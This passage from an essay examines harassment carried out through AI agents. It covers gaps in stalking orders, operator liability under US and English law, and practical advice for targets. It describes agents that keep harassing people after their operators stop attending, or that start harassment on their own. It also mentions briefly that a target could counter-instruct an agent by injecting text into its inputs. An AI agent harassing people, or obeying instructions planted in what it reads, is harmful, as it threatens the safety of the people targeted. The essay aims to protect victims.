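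The orders help only if police ask for them or a case reaches court. Skevington (2026) interviewed practitioners for *Preventive justice and the policing of stalking in the UK* and found that many officers didn't know about the orders and that applying for one took a long time. She puts the conviction rate for stalking at 1.7% in the year to March 2023. According to the Victims' Commissioner's *Statement*, a 2024 review in London found that 45% of victims dropped their cases and that police took no further action on another 41% of complaints.

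Someone who harasses a woman through an AI agent can argue that he hasn't broken an order that says only "Do not contact her." A better order would forbid him to use software to contact her or publish anything about her, and would require him to shut down any agent already doing so and keep its records. English courts can impose any requirement they consider necessary to protect someone from a stalking risk, so they could probably order this now.

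Shutting down the agent matters even if the man is in hospital or prison. When FTAC's patients went into hospital, their letters usually stopped because nobody else was writing them. An agent with a timer and a paid account can continue the harassment without its operator. The target might conclude that treatment had failed, and police might arrest a recovering patient on a locked ward for breaching a court order. Whoever visits him therefore needs to ask what software he has running.

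Some stalkers use the court orders against them to stay in touch with their targets. *Переслідування стане одним злочином замість двох* (Закон і Бізнес, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of BBC reporting, explains that they apply to change the terms, which forces the target to deal with them again. The barrister Richard Wright, who reviewed the English stalking laws, suggested requiring stalkers to get a court's permission before applying. The government has promised only to study the idea. This requirement will become more urgent if an AI agent can draft a new application every week.

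### Who answers for what an agent does

Stalking laws are written on the assumption that a person does the stalking. The US federal statute applies to someone who uses the mail, the internet or another electronic service for a "course of conduct", meaning two or more acts that show a continuing purpose. The conduct must put the target in reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or cause or be likely to cause substantial emotional distress. The person must also intend to kill, injure, harass or intimidate someone, or to watch them for one of those purposes.

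An operator who types "keep going until she is afraid to leave the house" has put his intent in writing. Prosecutors could argue that every email the agent sent was his act, as it would be if he had scheduled forty emails in advance. That argument seems likely to succeed even if he objects that he acted only once. Someone who told an agent to "get my complaint taken seriously" and never looked at what it sent would be much harder to convict, because the federal offence requires intent and he may only have been careless.

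English law is stricter with careless people. Harassment of one person requires conduct on at least two occasions, but the harasser need not have known that it amounted to harassment if a reasonable person with the same information would have thought it did. Prosecutors would still have to show that the operator pursued the course of conduct, which would be difficult if he had only asked the agent to improve some code.

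In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court ruled that to convict someone of making threats, prosecutors must show at least recklessness, meaning that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that people would take his words as threats of violence. The defendant had sent a singer hundreds of Facebook messages and opened new accounts when she blocked him. An operator who reads one threat from his agent and leaves the agent running is probably reckless. If he never reads its messages and has no reason to expect threats, recklessness would be hard to show, so the rule gives operators a reason not to read them.

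A formal warning would remove that excuse. Once a police officer has told a man what his agent is doing, he knowingly allows every later message. New Zealand has a suitable tool in the law that took effect there in May 2026. Police can serve a notice after a single incident, whereas a criminal charge requires two acts within two years. Police had issued 918 notices and laid 140 charges by the end of August, according to News Wire's *918 stalking notices and 140 charges under new NZ law* (2026). Those figures don't show whether the notices worked, but a visit from the police seems well suited to someone who set up an agent in anger and forgot about it.

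If nobody ordered or knew about the harassment, probably nobody has committed a stalking offence, since software can't be convicted. The target could still sue the operator for negligence or defamation. A California law in force since January 2026, AB 316, prevents people who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence to a civil claim that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm. No court appears to have ruled on an operator's liability for harassment that an agent started on its own. The April order in Doe's case concerned OpenAI and her ex-boyfriend's account, not an agent.

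Britain's planned reform might partly help. The Home Office intends to replace the two stalking offences with one that focuses on what the perpetrator did. It is considering a test of how a reasonable person would be affected, which would protect targets who hide their fear or don't know that someone is following them. The Law Gazette reported that Wright's remit included stalking through new technology. But the government has given no date for a bill, and the proposed test wouldn't settle whether an AI agent's acts count as its operator's.

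### Advice to targets

Stalking specialists usually advise targets to tell the person once, clearly, that they want no contact, and then not to reply. Someone who gets an answer after thirty calls learns that it takes thirty calls to get one, and an intimacy seeker can treasure even an angry answer. Specialists also recommend keeping a record and telling other people. This advice comes mainly from experience with human stalkers.

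Not replying is still usually right, even though software has no such feelings. An agent may treat any reply as new material and answer it within a minute, and the reply confirms that somebody reads the address. The operator may also be waiting for a reply. Sending the agent instructions, such as "stop and delete your list", could work because language models sometimes follow instructions in text they process. But it could also make the agent do something worse, and it would show an attentive operator what to fix.

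Ignoring the messages may take longer to work when an AI agent sends them, because an agent won't get discouraged as a person can. If messages continue for three months after the target stops answering, that doesn't prove a determined man is behind them.

The advice to send a single clear refusal needs the most adjustment. A refusal makes it harder for the harasser to claim in court that he thought the victim welcomed his messages, but an operator who doesn't read the agent's inbox will never see one sent there. It is better for a lawyer, the police or the hosting company to send the refusal directly to the operator, if anyone can find him. When the operator is unknown, a public appeal may be worth trying, as it was for Shambaugh. It would be a bad idea for a woman who suspects her former partner, because he would learn that the campaign was working.

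Record-keeping is more important when the harasser uses an AI agent, and also more tiring. The target shouldn't have to read 300 messages a day to preserve them. A friend can collect them or an email rule can file them, as long as the originals are kept. The target should keep a separate diary of anything that happened offline, such as a car outside the house or a parcel, because these events require a person's involvement and an assessor will want to see them first. In England, she should also record lost sleep, missed work and changed routines, since prosecutors may still have to prove how the stalking affected her.

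Telling others is probably the most useful of these steps when an agent writes to people around the target. An employer who has been warned about false complaints will read forty of them very differently. The target should warn the people most likely to receive them, but share details such as a new address with very few people, because even a trusted friend can be the harasser, as Paris Shears discovered.
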